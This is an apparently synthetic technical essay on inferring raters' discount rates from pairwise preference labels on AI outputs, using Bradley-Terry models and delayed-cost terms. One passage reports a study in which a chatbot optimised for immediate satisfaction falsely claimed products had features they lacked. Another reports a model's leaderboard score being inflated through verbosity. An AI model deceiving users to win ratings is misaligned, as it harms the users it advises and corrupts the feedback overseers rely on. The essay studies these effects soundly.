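# Estimating a discount rate from pairwise preference labels on AI outputs

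## Preference labels, the Bradley-Terry model and discount functions

A preference label records which of two AI outputs to the same prompt a rater thinks is better. Companies that build language models collect these labels and train their models to produce more of what raters choose. Raters judge an output when they see it, but some of its bad effects come later, often for somebody else. A discount rate measures how quickly a bad effect loses weight in a person's choices as it moves further into the future. Psychologists and economists have long estimated such rates from choices between money now and money later. Choices between AI outputs could in principle be used in the same way. If raters mind a bad effect less the later it comes, they will choose the output that has it more often as the delay grows.

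Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to fix a bug and gets back two patches that work equally well today. Patch A is badly written, and somebody will have to spend four hours repairing it d days from now; patch B needs no repair. The four hours are a deferred cost, meaning a harm or expense that an output causes and that falls due after the rating. The wait of d days is the delay. Immediate quality is what a patch delivers at the time of rating, and we assume it is the same for both patches, so a rater who knows all about them can base a preference only on the repair. Nearly every such rater would choose patch B if the repair were due this afternoon, but many might choose at random if it were due in ten years, when the program may no longer exist. A discount rate describes how the preference for patch B weakens as the delay grows.

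### From labels to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without writing down a reward for each task. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip, and the system then learned to maximise the total predicted reward. With language models, two responses to one prompt replace the clips. The scoring network is called the reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, lists domain experts, other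 AI systems and automatic checkers as sources of labels alongside paid annotators.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) represent a typical entry in a preference dataset as a triplet of the prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. It doesn't record the rater's reasons or what the rater expected to happen three months later.

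The usual way to turn triplets into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output a score u and assumes that the log-odds of choosing one output over another equal the difference between their scores. Write p for the probability that a rater chooses patch A over patch B. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u_A - u_B .$$

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the odds, and solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}} .$$

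When two outputs have equal scores, raters choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 98% when they differ by 4. Estimation uses the formula in reverse. If 88 of 100 raters choose patch B when the repair is due today, patch B's score is about 2 higher than patch A's.

The logistic curve can be derived from a simple model of how raters choose. Suppose a rater's impression of each patch is its score plus a random disturbance, and the rater picks the patch with the higher impression. If the disturbances are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out this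 derivation for the more general case of ranking several items.

These scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both patches' scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, and therefore every probability too. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited labels of this kind would determine only the differences between scores, not the scores themselves.

The size of a difference needs care as well. Suppose raters value the patches in hours of work, with values v, and suppose the disturbances are s times as large as standard Gumbel ones. The probability of choosing patch A is then

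$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)/s}} ,$$

and the labels reveal only the quotient. A careful pool of raters and a hurried pool might mind the four hours equally, yet if the hurried pool's judgements are twice as noisy, its score gap will be 1 where the careful pool's is 2. So a Bradley-Terry gap is a gap in units of choice noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. For discounting, the difficulty is smaller than it looks, because a discount rate depends on a ratio of gaps. If the share of raters who choose patch B falls from 88% to 73% as the repair moves from today to 90 days out, the gap has halved, whatever s may be. That inference does assume that raters are equally noisy at both delays.

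The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong, because it forces all outputs into one consistent ranking and so cannot represent raters with circular preferences, as Fang and colleagues point out. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model to such data still gives a definite result, the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the raters' actual choice frequencies, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. A discount rate from such a fit is best thought of as an implied discount rate, meaning the rate that reproduces the labels under a stated model, regardless of how the raters actually made their choices.

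### Three discount functions

The discount factor, D(d), is the weight of a cost due in d days divided by the weight of the same cost due now, so D(0) = 1. A discount function gives this factor for every delay. Three forms are common.

The exponential form takes off the same proportion every day, like compound interest in reverse:

$$D(d) = e^{-\rho d} .$$

The hyperbolic form, which Franck (2024), in *Quantitative Models of Discounting*, credits to the psychologist James Mazur, falls quickly at first and slowly later:

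$$D(d) = \frac{1}{1+kd} .$$

Here k = 0 means no discounting at all, and the weight of a cost halves after 1/k days. The quasi-hyperbolic form, a favourite of economists, makes a single cut to everything that is not immediate and discounts exponentially from there:

$$D(0) = 1, \qquad D(d) = \beta e^{-\rho d} \ \text{ for } d > 0, \quad 0 < \beta \le 1 .$$

In the table the parameters are illustrative, and each set makes a cost lose half its weight in 90 days.

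| Form | Parameters (rates per day) | 0 days | 90 days | 365 days | Four hours due in a year count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ρ = 0.0077 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 14 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | k = 0.0111 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.198 | 47 minutes |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | β = 0.7, ρ = 0.00374 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.179 | 43 minutes |

The three discount functions agree at 90 days by construction. At a year, the exponential rater gives the repair very little value, while the other two still value it at more than half an hour. The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic rows look similar only because the table skips the first few days. After one day, the quasi-hyperbolic factor has already fallen to 0.70, while the hyperbolic factor is 0.99.

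The three functions also differ in whether a person who follows them sticks to a plan. Suppose the programmer can do a repair of two and a half hours today or leave it and face four hours in 90 days. Under all three functions the later job counts as two hours, so she leaves it. If both dates are moved a year later, the exponential function shrinks both jobs in the same proportion, so she still prefers the later one. Under the hyperbolic function the earlier job now counts as 0.49 hours and the later as 0.66, so she plans to do the early repair, but she changes her mind when the year is up. The quasi-hyperbolic function gives the same reversal (0.45 against 0.51). Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models*, count the ability to produce such reversals as an advantage of the hyperbolic model over the exponential.

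People's answers tend to depart from exponential discounting. *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2019) describes a small 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, in which students imagined winning 15 dollars in a lottery and said how much they would want instead if they had to wait. The median answers were 30 dollars for three months, 60 for a year and 100 for three years. The first answer implies that value halves in three months, as in the table. The implied exponential rate drops from 277% a year over three months to 139% over one year and 63% over three. The hyperbolic form fits better but still imperfectly, because the value of k that fits each answer falls from 4 per year to 3 to about 1.9. These answers also concerned monetary gains, and people may discount losses differently.

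Published discount rates vary too widely for anyone to simply borrow one. Becker and colleagues cite a review by Shane Frederick and others in which rates ranged from below zero to infinity, with most between 0% and 500%. They also use the review's distinction between time preference, which is wanting good things sooner, and time discounting, which is caring less about a later consequence for any reason, including doubt that it will happen. The rater who thinks the program may no longer be in use in ten years is time discounting, but need not be impatient.

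### Why the rate matters for alignment

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current training methods rely on signals of immediate satisfaction, including pairwise comparisons, and therefore on the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later. Their examples are mostly psychological. An assistant that finishes a student's exercise earns a good rating but may leave the student without the skill. A chatbot that always agrees is pleasant to talk to but may make spending time with people feel like hard work. The paper synthesizes other people's studies and presents training methods as one cause among several. It gives good reason to think that the labels miss some harms, but it doesn't measure how much weight raters give to the harms they do see.

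*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. A large language model played both the shopper and the evaluator. When the evaluator rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily over training while the shopper's true utility fell below zero, on a scale where buying a product that misses the requirement scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. One chatbot began claiming that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When the evaluator first saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and utility rose together. Discounting is a poor explanation of why they diverged under immediate rating, because the evaluator had false information about the product and would have objected at once if given the truth. Overlooking a harm and discounting it can produce the same labels, and telling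 them apart takes extra data.

The remedy also differs, and correcting for discounting requires an estimate of its size. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists myopia among documented biases that could sway raters, and mentions correcting for bias by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points to hyperbolic discounting in people's choices and warns that RLHF can inherit systematic irrationality from its raters. Suppose the labels implied that raters give an hour of repair half as much weight if it falls due in 90 days. A reward model that reproduced the labels faithfully would favour a patch that saves two and a half hours today but adds four hours of repair in three months. A developer who thinks an hour of repair matters equally whenever it falls due could undo this by doubling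 the weight on repair time at 90 days. At a year, the correction would be about fivefold if raters discount hyperbolically and about seventeenfold if they discount exponentially, so a general suspicion that raters are short-sighted is little help in choosing the correction.

### Has anyone estimated it?

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv found no published discount rate estimated from preference labels on AI outputs. The searches didn't cover news sites, forums or the wider web, so an estimate may exist there.

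Christiano and colleagues raised this idea in a footnote when they introduced the method. They noted that their formula assumes the rater is indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that inferring the human's discount function would also have been reasonable. They did not do so, and the result would have covered only the second or two that a clip lasts, whereas patch A's repair falls outside what the rater sees. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) showed that the formula assumed for the rater's preferences affects how well the learned reward functions perform. It mainly compared judging a clip by its summed reward with judging it by regret, roughly how far its actions fall short of the best available, rather than comparing discount functions.

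Several papers study related problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) infers a discount function from a person's observed actions but assumes the reward is known, whereas with preference labels the reward is also unknown. Others measure the patience of the language models themselves. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose, on a user's behalf, between 100 dollars now and various sums one month to five years later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives four models a standard 27-question money survey and finds discount rates (k) between 0.0016 and 0.0025 under default settings, compared with 0.013 for human controls. At those rates, a reward loses half its value after 400 days or more for the models and after 77 days for the people. A model's answers to a money questionnaire may depend as much on the finance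 textbooks in its training data as on any preference label, so these figures may not reflect the raters' own patience.

The study by Becker and colleagues is the closest in subject to the two patches. It asked 33 developers at two companies to choose between building a feature and making a longer-term investment in a program's architecture, and found widespread discounting and large differences between individuals. The developers answered a questionnaire designed for the purpose, and the study did not involve AI output.

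The main gap is in the labels, since the statistical methods are in decent shape. Kvam and colleagues combine the hyperbolic function with the same logistic choice rule as the Bradley-Terry model, using a multiplier m in place of the 1/s above. They recover k well from simulated answers to 27 questions, except at extreme rates. (They describe a large m as making choices more random, but under their formula it makes them less random.) Every question in such a survey states both amounts and both delays, and the person answering is also the one who will wait, at least in imagination. But a preference label for patch A includes neither the four hours nor the d days, and the rater will probably never have to deal with the repair.

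## What the rate means when raters do not bear the delay

The rater won't do the repair and earns the same fee whichever patch she chooses, so a discount rate fitted to her labels may not describe her own patience. Her aim in choosing determines whose rate it is and what kind of rate it is.

### Four readings of one number

Suppose the labels imply that a repair needed in 90 days counts half as much as one needed today. The rater may have chosen the patch she would want for herself. If she cares half as much about her own repairs when they are three months away, she would discount the user's repairs in the same way. The fitted rate would then measure her time preference rather than the user's.

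The rater may instead have tried to predict what the user would choose, assuming that a programmer with a bug to fix this afternoon gives little thought to next quarter. The estimated rate is then her forecast of the user's rate, which can be wrong.

The rater may instead have judged what would be good for the user, ignoring what he would choose. She might then give an hour the same weight no matter when it is due, or give later hours less weight because the program may be gone by then.

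The rater may also have been following instructions. If the labelling company tells raters to reward whatever works today and use ease of maintenance as a tiebreaker, the rate reflects the company's policy.

One set of labels can't separate these readings. An experimenter can separate them by changing one circumstance at a time.

| If the rate reflects | it should change when | and stay the same when |
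|---|---|---|
| the rater's own time preference | patient raters replace impatient ones | raters learn what this user usually chooses |
| a prediction of the user's choice | raters learn what this user usually chooses | raters learn how those choices worked out for him |
| a judgement of the user's good | raters learn how his past choices worked out for him | raters learn only what he usually chooses |
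| compliance with instructions | the company rewrites the instructions | new raters work under the old instructions |

The readings overlap in practice because people often predict others' choices by starting from their own. A correlation between raters' own patience and the implied rate would therefore fit both prediction and projection. A better test gives patient raters an impatient user. In this test, patch A saves the user two and a half hours today but takes four hours of his time in 90 days, and the raters know that he nearly always takes the quick fix. A patient rater who projects her own preference will still pick patch B, while one who predicts his choice will switch to patch A. A rater who judges what is good for the user may also stay with patch B, but she should reconsider if she learns that his earlier quick fixes served him well.

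A company's instructions to raters can also determine the estimated rate. Raters told to "choose what the user would choose" must still decide how much weight to give a delayed repair. The instruction "count all maintenance within a year as if it were due today" fixes that weight for them. Compliance explains the rate only in the second case, and evidence of it would be close agreement among raters who differ in their own patience and in their opinion of the user.

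### Choosing for somebody else

Psychologists have run experiments with money that resemble the rater's position, and have found mixed results on whether people are more or less patient for others than for themselves.

O'Connell, Christakou and colleagues (2013), in *The role of empathy in choosing rewards from another's perspective*, asked people to choose as if they were somebody they knew. Each participant listed acquaintances in order of closeness, and the researchers used the 4th as a close person and the 43rd as a distant one. Participants made hypothetical choices between a smaller sum at once and £100 after a delay of one week to 18 months. Among the 63 people in the analysis, the area under the discount curve, which is larger for more patient choices, was 24% smaller for the distant person than for the participants themselves. The area for the close person fell in between, but its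 difference from each of the other two was not statistically clear. Participants who scored higher on empathy questionnaires discounted somewhat less on the distant person's behalf.

*Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are* (Ziegler and Tunney, 2012) reports the opposite pattern. Seventy undergraduates answered 450 hypothetical questions about whether they, a relative, a best friend or a stranger should accept a sum now or wait between a week and five years for $1,000. Discount rates fell as the relationship became more distant and were lowest for strangers, but the rates for best friends were about the same as for the participants themselves.

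O'Connell and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. Their participants imagined how the other person would respond, whereas Ziegler and Tunney used the word "should", which invites a judgement about what is best. If they are right, predicting the other person's response made participants impatient and judging what was best for that person made them patient, so a small change in labelling instructions could decide whether raters look more or less patient than users. But neither team varied the wording. Ziegler and Tunney also used "should" when they asked participants about their own money, so the word can explain the result only if it increases patience more when people think about strangers than when they think about themselves.

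*Other People's Money* (Vlaev, Wallace and colleagues, 2017) used real payments. Forty-five London students each made 240 choices between a smaller sum within two weeks and a larger one up to 25 weeks away. A third of the choices were for themselves, and the rest were for anonymous participants in the same session, who were also choosing for them. Each student received the money from one randomly drawn choice, made either by them or by another student on their behalf. Among the 41 students whose choices the model fitted well enough, discounting was steeper for others than for themselves (p = 0.006), although 14 of them showed the reverse, mostly by a negligible margin. Choices for others were also noisier. The half of the students whose choices for others were noisiest picked the later payment for them 68% of the time, compared with 82% in the other half.

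Vlaev and colleagues interpret this as caution by people who are unsure what the other person wants. Noise could also produce some of it. A person who chooses at random takes the later payment half the time, so extra noise lowers any share above half.

Uncertainty can also make a perfectly patient rater look impatient. Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll (2024), in *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, review a model by the economists Gabaix and Laibson in which people picture a future event imperfectly and correct for their own imprecision. In a simple version, the rater believes before she looks that deferred costs are scattered around zero with variance τ². She then pictures the actual cost, c, with a random error whose variance grows with the delay, as σ²d. The more error she expects, the more she shrinks her picture towards zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, her estimate is on average

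$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2 d}\,c = \frac{c}{1+(\sigma^2/\tau^2)\,d} .$$

This is the hyperbolic function with k = σ²/τ². With k = 0.0111 per day, as in the earlier table, the error variance equals τ² after 90 days, so the rater counts four hours of repair at that delay as two. A more precise description of the repair would lower this rater's rate, but it shouldn't change the rate of a rater who is only impatient.

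Raters' discount curves may differ from users' in shape as well as steepness. Persson and colleagues describe an experiment by another team in which people scheduled paid work over three weeks for themselves and for others. People gave special weight to the present in their own schedules, but not when they chose for others or traded their own work against someone else's. If raters do the same, the quasi-hyperbolic β, which the earlier table set at 0.7, would be close to 1 in their labels. Four hours of repair due tomorrow would then count as about four hours, rather than 2.8. A user who gives special weight to the present could therefore disagree with a rater who has the same long-run rate.

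These experiments did not involve AI outputs, but beliefs about what happens next also affect AI labels. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some raters a video of a simulated self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it crashing. The raters then compared pairs of clips of lawful driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who saw the crash leaned more towards caution than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015, a small effect), though neither group differed clearly from a control group that saw no video. The analysis used 46 people per group out of 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Because the attention checks and confidence ratings came after the video, this filtering may itself have made the groups differ. Still, the result suggests that a rate can arise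 without any time preference, since a rater who expects AI tools to make the repair trivial within 90 days will give those four hours little weight.

### Developers and work that pays off later

Becker and colleagues gave 33 Greek developers a questionnaire that used working time instead of money. Each developer imagined managing a project that was a week ahead of schedule. They could spend the five spare days building a feature planned for the next stage, or integrating a software library that added no new function but had a 60% chance of saving work over the rest of the project. They wrote down the smallest saving, in days, that would make them choose the library, first for a one-year project and then for projects of up to ten years. Any answer below 8.3 days implies an expected loss, since 60% of 8.3 days is the five days invested.

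Answers ranged from 1 to 80 days, and the typical developer asked for a larger saving on longer projects. Three developers asked for the same saving at every length, which implies no discounting. The other developers' rates varied widely for short projects and less at ten years. *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the study, puts the original median rate at about 70% for the step from one year to two and about 40% for the step from four years to five. Under the continuous-compounding formula used in both studies, a rate of 70% a year doubles the required saving for each extra year of waiting.

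The replication covered 129 people in six countries, 13 of them students. Their answers ranged even more widely, from 1 to 700 days, and the median rate was again positive and declined with project length. Respondents with experience in more areas of software work discounted less. The median area under the curve was 2.46 for those with narrow experience and 9 for those with broad experience. Someone who gives the same answer at every project length also scores 9, so the typical broadly experienced respondent may hardly have discounted at all. Breadth of experience was the only one of five background factors to show a clear association with discounting (p = 0.02), so the finding needs confirming. If it holds up, a labelling company that hires engineers with varied careers would get a lower rate than one that hires narrow specialists, and a pooled rate would depend on the mix of engineers.

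One of several obstacles to using these figures for ratings of AI-written code is that they treat a project's length as a delay. The library saves work throughout the project, so if the savings arrive evenly, extending a project from one year to two delays the average saving by only six months. A rate of 70% a year then becomes roughly 140%. On the other hand, some respondents seem to have thought of the savings as yearly, which would make their stated demands too low.

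The form of the question matters too. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that people show lower discount rates when they fill in a blank, as these developers did, than when they pick one of two options, as raters do. The developers also knew how large and how likely the saving was, and they were considering a gain, whereas patch A brings a loss.

An imagined manager isn't in a rater's position either, because the manager's own project gets the savings. In an earlier study that Becker and colleagues mention, developers were more willing to recommend fixing flawed code in somebody else's project than in their own. They may have been more patient on behalf of others, or they may just have found it easy to recommend work that somebody else would do. A rater who prefers a well-written patch can likewise show good judgement without doing any of the work. The two studies make it likely that programmers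 discount delayed work and differ a great deal in how much, but they can't provide a value of ρ for labels.

### The objection that nothing is at stake

An economist might object that the labels contain no time preference to measure, because the rater receives no utility from the patch at either date. She doesn't bear the burden of patch B today or of patch A in 90 days. On this view, she is giving an opinion about other people's work, and fitting a discount function to that opinion adds only numerical precision.

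The evidence is against the part of this objection that concerns payment. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 120 students in Seville and 721 people in northern Nigeria to real payment, a one-in-ten chance of payment, or no payment. Everyone made 20 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, half between today and one month from now and half between one month and seven. In both places, average discount factors were nearly the same with and without payment. In Nigeria, the average β was 0.742 with payment and 0.003 lower without it. All the Nigerian measures also passed an equivalence test, which required any difference to be smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, but in the smaller Seville sample only β passed.

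There are two reservations. In Nigeria, unpaid answers about the longer delay had a 21% larger standard deviation than paid ones, so an unpaid study would need almost 50% more people to be equally precise. Also, 65% of Nigerian participants took the sooner sum every time for the short delay, and 80% did for the long one. Payment could hardly have made them look more impatient, and the sums on offer may have been too small to show whether it made them more patient. A one-in-ten chance of payment was no improvement. In Nigeria, it produced slightly more patient answers about the longer delay, with at least as much noise as no payment.

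More importantly, all these people were choosing about their own money, real or imagined, whereas a rater has nothing of her own to wait for, even in imagination. The experiment therefore gives good reason to trust a rater's answers to hypothetical questions about her own patience, but not to treat her labels as evidence of it. Those answers would help test whether she projects her patience onto the user.

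A better reply is to drop the claim about time preference. A developer who trains a reward model on the labels needs to know how much a delayed hour counts in them, and the implied rate measures this even if no rater felt impatient. Fagerholm and colleagues similarly conclude only that people behave as if they discount, and they point out that staff turnover and project cycles can make it reasonable to care less about distant outcomes.

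This reply works as long as conditions stay the same. If labels from one pool of raters give a repair half weight at 90 days, new labels from that pool should too, provided the instructions are the same and the patches are similar.

Suppose two pools both give the repair half weight, one because its raters predict the choices of hurried users and the other because its raters go by their own patience. The company then starts selling to programmers who maintain their own code for years, and it tells both pools. The first pool will probably start to favour patch B more strongly, while the second has no reason to change. This difference doesn't show in the old labels, so the implied rate can fit those labels accurately and still fail to predict new ones.

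The reply also doesn't help a developer correct the rate. Earlier, a developer doubled the weight on repairs due in 90 days to undo the raters' discounting. That makes sense if the raters projected their own impatience, because their impatience is no reason to leave a stranger with more work. If they correctly predicted what users want, the doubling overrides what users want. The developer may have good reasons to do that, but he isn't correcting a mistake by the raters. If the raters allowed for the chance that the program will be scrapped, the doubling ignores a sensible judgement. And if they were following a rule about maintenance, it would be simpler to rewrite the rule and collect new labels.

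### Stating the target before fitting

Identical labels can call for different corrections, so researchers should write down what they are trying to estimate before they fit a model. They can do so with the following steps.

1. **Choose the use.** To describe a dataset, an implied rate is enough. To learn how users discount, or to correct a reward model, researchers also need evidence about which reading is right.

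2. **Name everyone involved.** The statement should identify the raters, the person whose perspective they take and the person who will do the repair. The last of these can change with the delay. Suppose the user would do a repair due today himself, but there is an even chance that a successor will do one due in 90 days. If raters give a successor's hour 60% of the weight of the user's, the average weight falls to 80% by 90 days without any discounting of time.

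3. **Put the perspective into the question.** "Which patch would you want if this were your program?" asks for the rater's own preference. "Which patch would this user choose?" asks for a prediction, and "Which patch would leave this user better off over the next two years?" asks for a judgement of his good. With an existing dataset, researchers should look up the instructions the raters actually saw. If these asked only for the "better" output, the perspective is unknown, and the target can be no more than an implied rate.

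4. **Decide which reasons for discounting count.** A researcher who wants to exclude doubt about the program's future can tell raters that it will stay in use. Not everyone will take this at face value. Becker and colleagues fixed the library's chance of success at 60%, and some developers still added doubts of their own.

5. **Say in advance what would count against the chosen reading.** Some raters can label the same pairs under a second wording, and all of them can answer a short survey about their own choices. Information about the user's past choices, given to a random half of the raters, would test whether they are predicting. Raters who see the later outcome itself need separate treatment, because for them the delay is already over.

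For the two patches, the researchers might write, "We estimate a daily discount rate from professional programmers' predictions of this user's choice. The rate applies to an hour of repair that the user will do himself, at delays of one day to one year, and assumes the program stays in use." If information about the user's past choices doesn't change the programmers' labels, the researchers can still report the number as an implied rate, but they should not call it a prediction of what the user wants.

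## Adding a delayed cost to the Bradley-Terry model

The basic Bradley-Terry model gives patch A a single score that combines the quality of today's fix with the four hours of repair. To estimate a discount rate from the labels, researchers need a separate repair term that shrinks as the delay grows. Chatbot leaderboards already use separate terms for the length and formatting of an answer, so their models are a good place to start.

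### Length and formatting terms on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now Arena.ai, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score per chatbot. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to find out how much of a score came from style:

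$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = m_A - m_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4 .$$

Here m is a chatbot's score, and each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature: length, headers, lists or bold text. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) then differ by 0.02 and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The analysts rescale each z to a common spread and estimate the coefficients γ together with the scores. If two answers have the same style, every z is zero and only the scores matter. Li and colleagues warned that their analysis was observational and that longer answers may also be better.

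Any other measurable feature can have its own term. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added terms for the number of emoji and the emotional tone of the answer. The method also resisted an attempt to game it in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model as the judge. Telling the chatbot Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style terms in the equation, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary version 41.7.

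*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent coefficients. People voted in two rounds on answers from ten chatbots trained by AI systems and one trained by NVIDIA. The table gives each coefficient to two decimal places with its 95% interval, next to the values Arena.ai published in 2024.

| Feature | Arena.ai, 2024 | Round 1 (795 votes) | Round 2 (1,096 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
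| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

In the second round, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 1.48 times the odds of winning (e^0.39), which raises an even chance to 60%. The coefficient for bold text fell to about zero between the rounds, but the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain much of the drop. The new coefficients also differ from the 2024 values. Length mattered far more than formatting in 2024, whereas list items had the largest coefficient in the first new round. The voters and questions were different, and so was the standard deviation of each feature, which sets the unit of its coefficient.

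A coefficient also depends on what else is in the equation. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena. Among the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, one standard deviation more bold text went with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the equation contained only formatting. Adding length and language features, such as variety of vocabulary, reduced the figure to 11.0% (8.8 to 13.6). Answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long, so the fitted model splits the association with winning between the two. Even the 11.0% may not be an effect of bold text, since good chatbots may both write better answers and format them more.

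A coefficient for repair hours would have the same weakness. Badly written code may also be short or thinly commented, and raters may react to those traits without considering the repair.

### A term for the repair

Repair time has to enter the leaderboard equation in hours, not as a difference divided by a sum, the form used for answer length. Patch A needs four hours of repair and patch B needs none, so that fraction would be (4 − 0)/(4 + 0) = 1, and it would still be 1 if patch A needed forty hours. Discounting the hours wouldn't change the fraction, because the discount factor would multiply both the top and the bottom. The coefficient on the hours also has to vary with the delay, whereas the leaderboard gives a feature the same coefficient in every vote.

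The score of a single patch is its immediate quality, q, minus a penalty for the repair:

$$u = q - \kappa\, D(d)\, c .$$

The cost c is the number of hours, D(d) is the discount factor at a delay of d days, and κ (kappa) is the weight of an hour due now. Subtracting patch B's score from patch A's gives the log-odds of choosing patch A:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (q_A - q_B) - \kappa\,\big[D(d_A)\,c_A - D(d_B)\,c_B\big] .$$

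The first bracket is the difference in immediate quality. The second is the difference in discounted cost, which κ converts from hours into log-odds. If κ is 0.3, an hour of repair due today lowers the share of raters who choose a patch from 50% to 43%, other things being equal. The two patches have the same immediate quality and patch B has no delayed cost, so the equation reduces to −κD(d) × 4.

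Immediate quality needs its own parameters, just as the leaderboard needs a score for each chatbot. Without chatbot scores, Zilinskas and colleagues would have put the figure for bold text at 29.1% rather than 11.0%, because the chatbots that people preferred also used more of it. For code, researchers could give each pair of patches one quality difference that stays the same at every delay, and could add style terms.

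The equation also assumes that the effects of quality and cost add up. A rater who rejects any patch that needs more than three hours of repair, however well it works, breaks this assumption. Researchers can check for this by adding the product of quality and cost as a term. When Zilinskas and colleagues added all ten pairwise products of their formatting features, none had a clear effect after they corrected for the number of tests.

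To fit the model, researchers look for the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable. Let y be 1 if the rater in comparison i chose patch A and 0 if she chose patch B, and let p be the probability of patch A under the equation. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood,

$$\ln L = \sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big] .$$

Huang and colleagues enter a tie as y = ½, which works here too. With a known discount rate, the discounted hours can be calculated directly, and the model becomes a logistic regression that any statistics package can run. A simple way to fit the whole model is therefore to run the regression for a range of discount rates and keep the rate with the highest likelihood.

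### A rate from two shares

With one cost size and two delays, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose raters choose patch A 23.1% of the time when the four hours are due now and 31.0% of the time when they are due in 90 days. These shares, like all the patch figures below, are invented. The log-odds are −1.2 and −0.8.

Write β(d) for the amount that the repair takes off patch A's log-odds at delay d, so that β(0) = 1.2 and β(90) = 0.8. This coefficient has nothing to do with the β of the quasi-hyperbolic function, which never has a delay in brackets after it. In the model, β(d) = κD(d)c, and dividing one coefficient by another removes both κ and c:

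$$\frac{\beta(d_2)}{\beta(d_1)} = \frac{\kappa\, D(d_2)\, c}{\kappa\, D(d_1)\, c} = \frac{D(d_2)}{D(d_1)} .$$

The discount factor at 90 days is therefore 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. Four hours of repair in three months weigh as much as two hours and 40 minutes today. Under exponential discounting the ratio on the right equals e to the power −ρ(d₂ − d₁), and taking logarithms gives the rate:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln\big(\beta(d_1)/\beta(d_2)\big)}{d_2 - d_1} = \frac{\ln(1.2/0.8)}{90} \approx 0.0045 \text{ per day.}$$

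At that rate a cost loses half its weight in about 154 days.

Choice noise cancels along with κ, provided raters are equally noisy about both repairs. Raters twice as noisy would choose patch A 35.4% and 40.1% of the time, which gives the same discount rate. The ratio also doesn't depend on how annoyance grows with hours, because the repair takes the same number of hours at both delays. It would be the same even if four hours were three times as annoying as two.

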